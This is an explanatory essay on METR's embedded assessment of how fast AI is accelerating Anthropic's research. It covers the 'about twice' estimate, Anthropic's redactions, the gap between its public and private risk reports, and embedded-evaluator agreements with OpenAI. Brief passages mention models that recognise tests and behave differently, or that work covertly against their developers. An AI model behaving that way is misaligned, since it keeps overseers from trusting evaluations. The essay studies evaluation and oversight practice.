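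METR saw data of a kind that no customer sees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model first learns from text, and from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards successful behaviour. METR also saw benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and how much computing power went into each area of training.

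Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore seems to have worked largely from Anthropic's own measurements.

METR could not run a randomised trial either. Anthropic would have had to bar some of its teams from using AI for months, and METR's second programming trial had already shown how hard it is to find even individual developers who will accept that. Instead, METR compared the company's recent pace with its earlier pace. This can show that the pace changed, but it is much weaker than a trial at showing why.

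### How METR got to "about twice"

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's method resembles the Rasch model described above, except that it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark instead of each question. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen before and after October 2025.

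A commenter on the forum LessWrong later redrew METR's graph. In dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the recent trend is 29 points a year. METR put the recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, so the earlier trend must have been about

29 / 1.9 ≈ 15 points a year

At the new pace, one year brings nearly two years' worth of the old progress. METR gave several versions of the estimate:

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
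|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.1 in the second row means hardly any acceleration, so the result depends a good deal on choices that analysts could reasonably make differently. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, so that some of the later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide.

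METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable answer, because benchmarks mostly contain such tasks. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover work such as choosing which experiment is worth running. The index also has no natural unit, unlike the hours in METR's programming trials. If a point near the top of the scale represents less real progress than a point lower down, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

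### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips, hiring better people or having a good idea. METR had data on computing and headcount, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

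The meaning of "80% of a doubling" is ambiguous. If the extra progress is divided up by addition, AI alone would make the pace 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old one. If the causes multiply each other, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure forecasters at the AI Futures Project use. The two results are close, and both are much more precise than the guess they are based on.

That guess has already changed other forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new ones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR's report. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would make human researchers dispensable at a leading company before 2029. Now all of them think this will probably happen in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slow down. They say they are relying on METR being right, but most of them cannot have seen the evidence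 needed to check this.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR wrote that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence for them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

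The reason is plausible, since a competitor could save months by learning which training methods had worked and how much computing they took. But the same reason would apply to almost any evidence about why Anthropic's research is going faster, which was the subject of the assessment.

Under these terms, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Publishing that evidence might therefore not settle the matter.

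METR reported that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A *bottleneck* here is anything that could stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of chips for testing new ideas. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders have to take on trust what may be the most important forecast in the report.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) therefore discusses the findings based on the same public text that outside readers have.

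### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what the company had written privately. Anthropic publishes *risk reports* arguing that the danger from its current models is acceptably low. The August report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing or other inputs.

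The private version of the August report was less sure than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

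METR's criticism is right. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it relied on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is too small for anyone to measure. The 95% interval in METR's later estimate, from 1.5 to 2.8, is more than 40 times as wide as that difference. A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the company privately thought it might be above it.

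In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider working from public documents could not have found the discrepancy between the two versions.

### What a reader can check

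METR's graph includes scores for unreleased models as well as public ones, so anyone can fit a different line to the points. dprkay did so and preferred an explanation in which progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest line of models, and then continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits the points quite well. The two explanations have different implications because a single jump from building a larger model may not happen again.

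Outsiders can also test the public models themselves. They cannot test the unreleased ones, read the interviews or see how METR arrived at 80%.

Estimates made without any access are even cruder. Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful because agents increase the amount of code far more than the number of releases, as the section on programming described. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

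### Two sets of terms

METR began its eleven weeks at Anthropic before the company formalised a closer arrangement. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

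| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo Research for four months, plus teams from the others |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with company equipment and workspace | Whatever each agreed assessment needs, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and talks with staff |
| Subject | Risk assessments in general | An agreed scope for each assessor |
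| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |

Some details of Anthropic's side come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and, in Japan, from 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

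The lack of a veto is a real protection, which Vals AI gave up when it let legal vendors withdraw their scores. But the November report shows how much a company can hold back without one. METR was free to publish its figure of "about twice", but Anthropic could stop it from explaining much of the reasoning behind that figure.

OpenAI's terms give narrower access but are more explicit about redaction, at least for one assessor, Apollo Research. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

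Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may report that it declined. The rule protects readers against one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company some control over whether the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it is published. Employees who know about the rule may also be less candid.

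OpenAI's agreements with the evaluators differ a lot in scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will check four claims, for example that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. He also argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. None of the scopes he describes covers how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so they won't provide a comparison for METR's result for Anthropic.

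### Who pays METR, and where the universities are

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organisation TED. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. Its website also lists a partnership with the UK government's AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office.

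Neither company has named a university group among its embedded evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The closest academic equivalent in the earlier cases is the study of GitHub Copilot inside three companies, but its researchers did not see how Microsoft developed the product.

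Universities would find the terms awkward even if a company invited them. A doctoral student would struggle to base a thesis on evidence that someone else may remove, and a journal's reviewers could not examine that evidence. Many academics still want such access. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Daniel Ho, a co-author of Stanford's study of legal research tools. The signatories also ask for broader access for independent researchers, because embedded evaluators cannot meet every need for oversight.

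### Is deep access the only way?

Evaluators who want to work inside companies argue that testing the finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

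These arguments are about safety, but the first two also apply to measuring research. A company's best models may be unreleased, and how much they help depends on how its staff use them. METR's case supports this, because Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

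By Mowshowitz's account, scores from recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had already published in the document accompanying one of its Haiku models. That difference is well within METR's margin of error. Access was probably more useful for the evidence it gave METR on causes and bottlenecks. Because Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, METR's readers know only somewhat more than an outsider could, though METR itself may know a good deal more.

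Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) names this problem in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's assessment is harder to repeat than the Mount Sinai triage test because another team would need Anthropic's permission to obtain the same records.

Cotra had raised a related objection before the report came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued, speaking for herself, that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Accountants can audit a company because their profession has settled rules for what the numbers mean. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about it that anyone could check. She wants the evidence made public so that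 researchers can argue over it and develop such methods. Judgments such as METR's 80% would benefit from this.

A separate worry is that METR depends on Anthropic, whose permission it needs to return. Epoch AI's dependence on OpenAI raised the same worry. The record so far is reassuring. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

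The finding that the pace had doubled is harder to interpret as a sign of courage. It is partly unwelcome for Anthropic because it suggests that the company has reached a threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast. The commercial incentive is therefore not clearly for or against this finding, unlike in the legal and coding cases.

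Companies also choose their evaluators, and could prefer friendly ones. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Mowshowitz cites press reports that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. The refusal could suggest independence, but the offer also shows how close the two companies are. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect what the public learns about each.

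### What the standards ask for

The evaluators respond to these objections by proposing better terms. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, a company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The Accenture arrangement seems to conflict with the condition on other business. The evaluators also propose that companies embed several organisations, let them say where they disagree, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies should also protect them against lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering result.

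The forum accepts redactions in published work to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only for a limited time. A time limit would suit the Anthropic case because details that could help a competitor in November 2026 will probably be of little use to one in 2028, when they could still show whether METR had judged correctly.

The AEF-1 standard, a more formal version of such terms, has some early adopters, including METR. Apollo Research, one of the organisations with the most to gain from embedding, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

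The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary for developers. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models for serious risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access to released models and, under certain conditions, not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings. These promises cover tests of models and do not oblige a developer to let outsiders measure how fast its research is going.

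### Do companies act on the findings?

An accurate, independent evaluation can still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 179 findings in these reports as significant risks, and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%).

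The figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because the study counted a response only if the company had documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and had explicitly credited the finding. A developer that fixed a flaw without saying so would count as not having responded. Casper signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he has a public position on the subject. But customers can't see an undisclosed fix either, and the study's narrower conclusion, that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently, still holds. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of 211 findings, and the action was binding in only one case.

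Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how hard responses are to classify. METR expected the company to revise its February report in line with the review. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may well have prompted the change, but Anthropic did not base it on METR's measurement.
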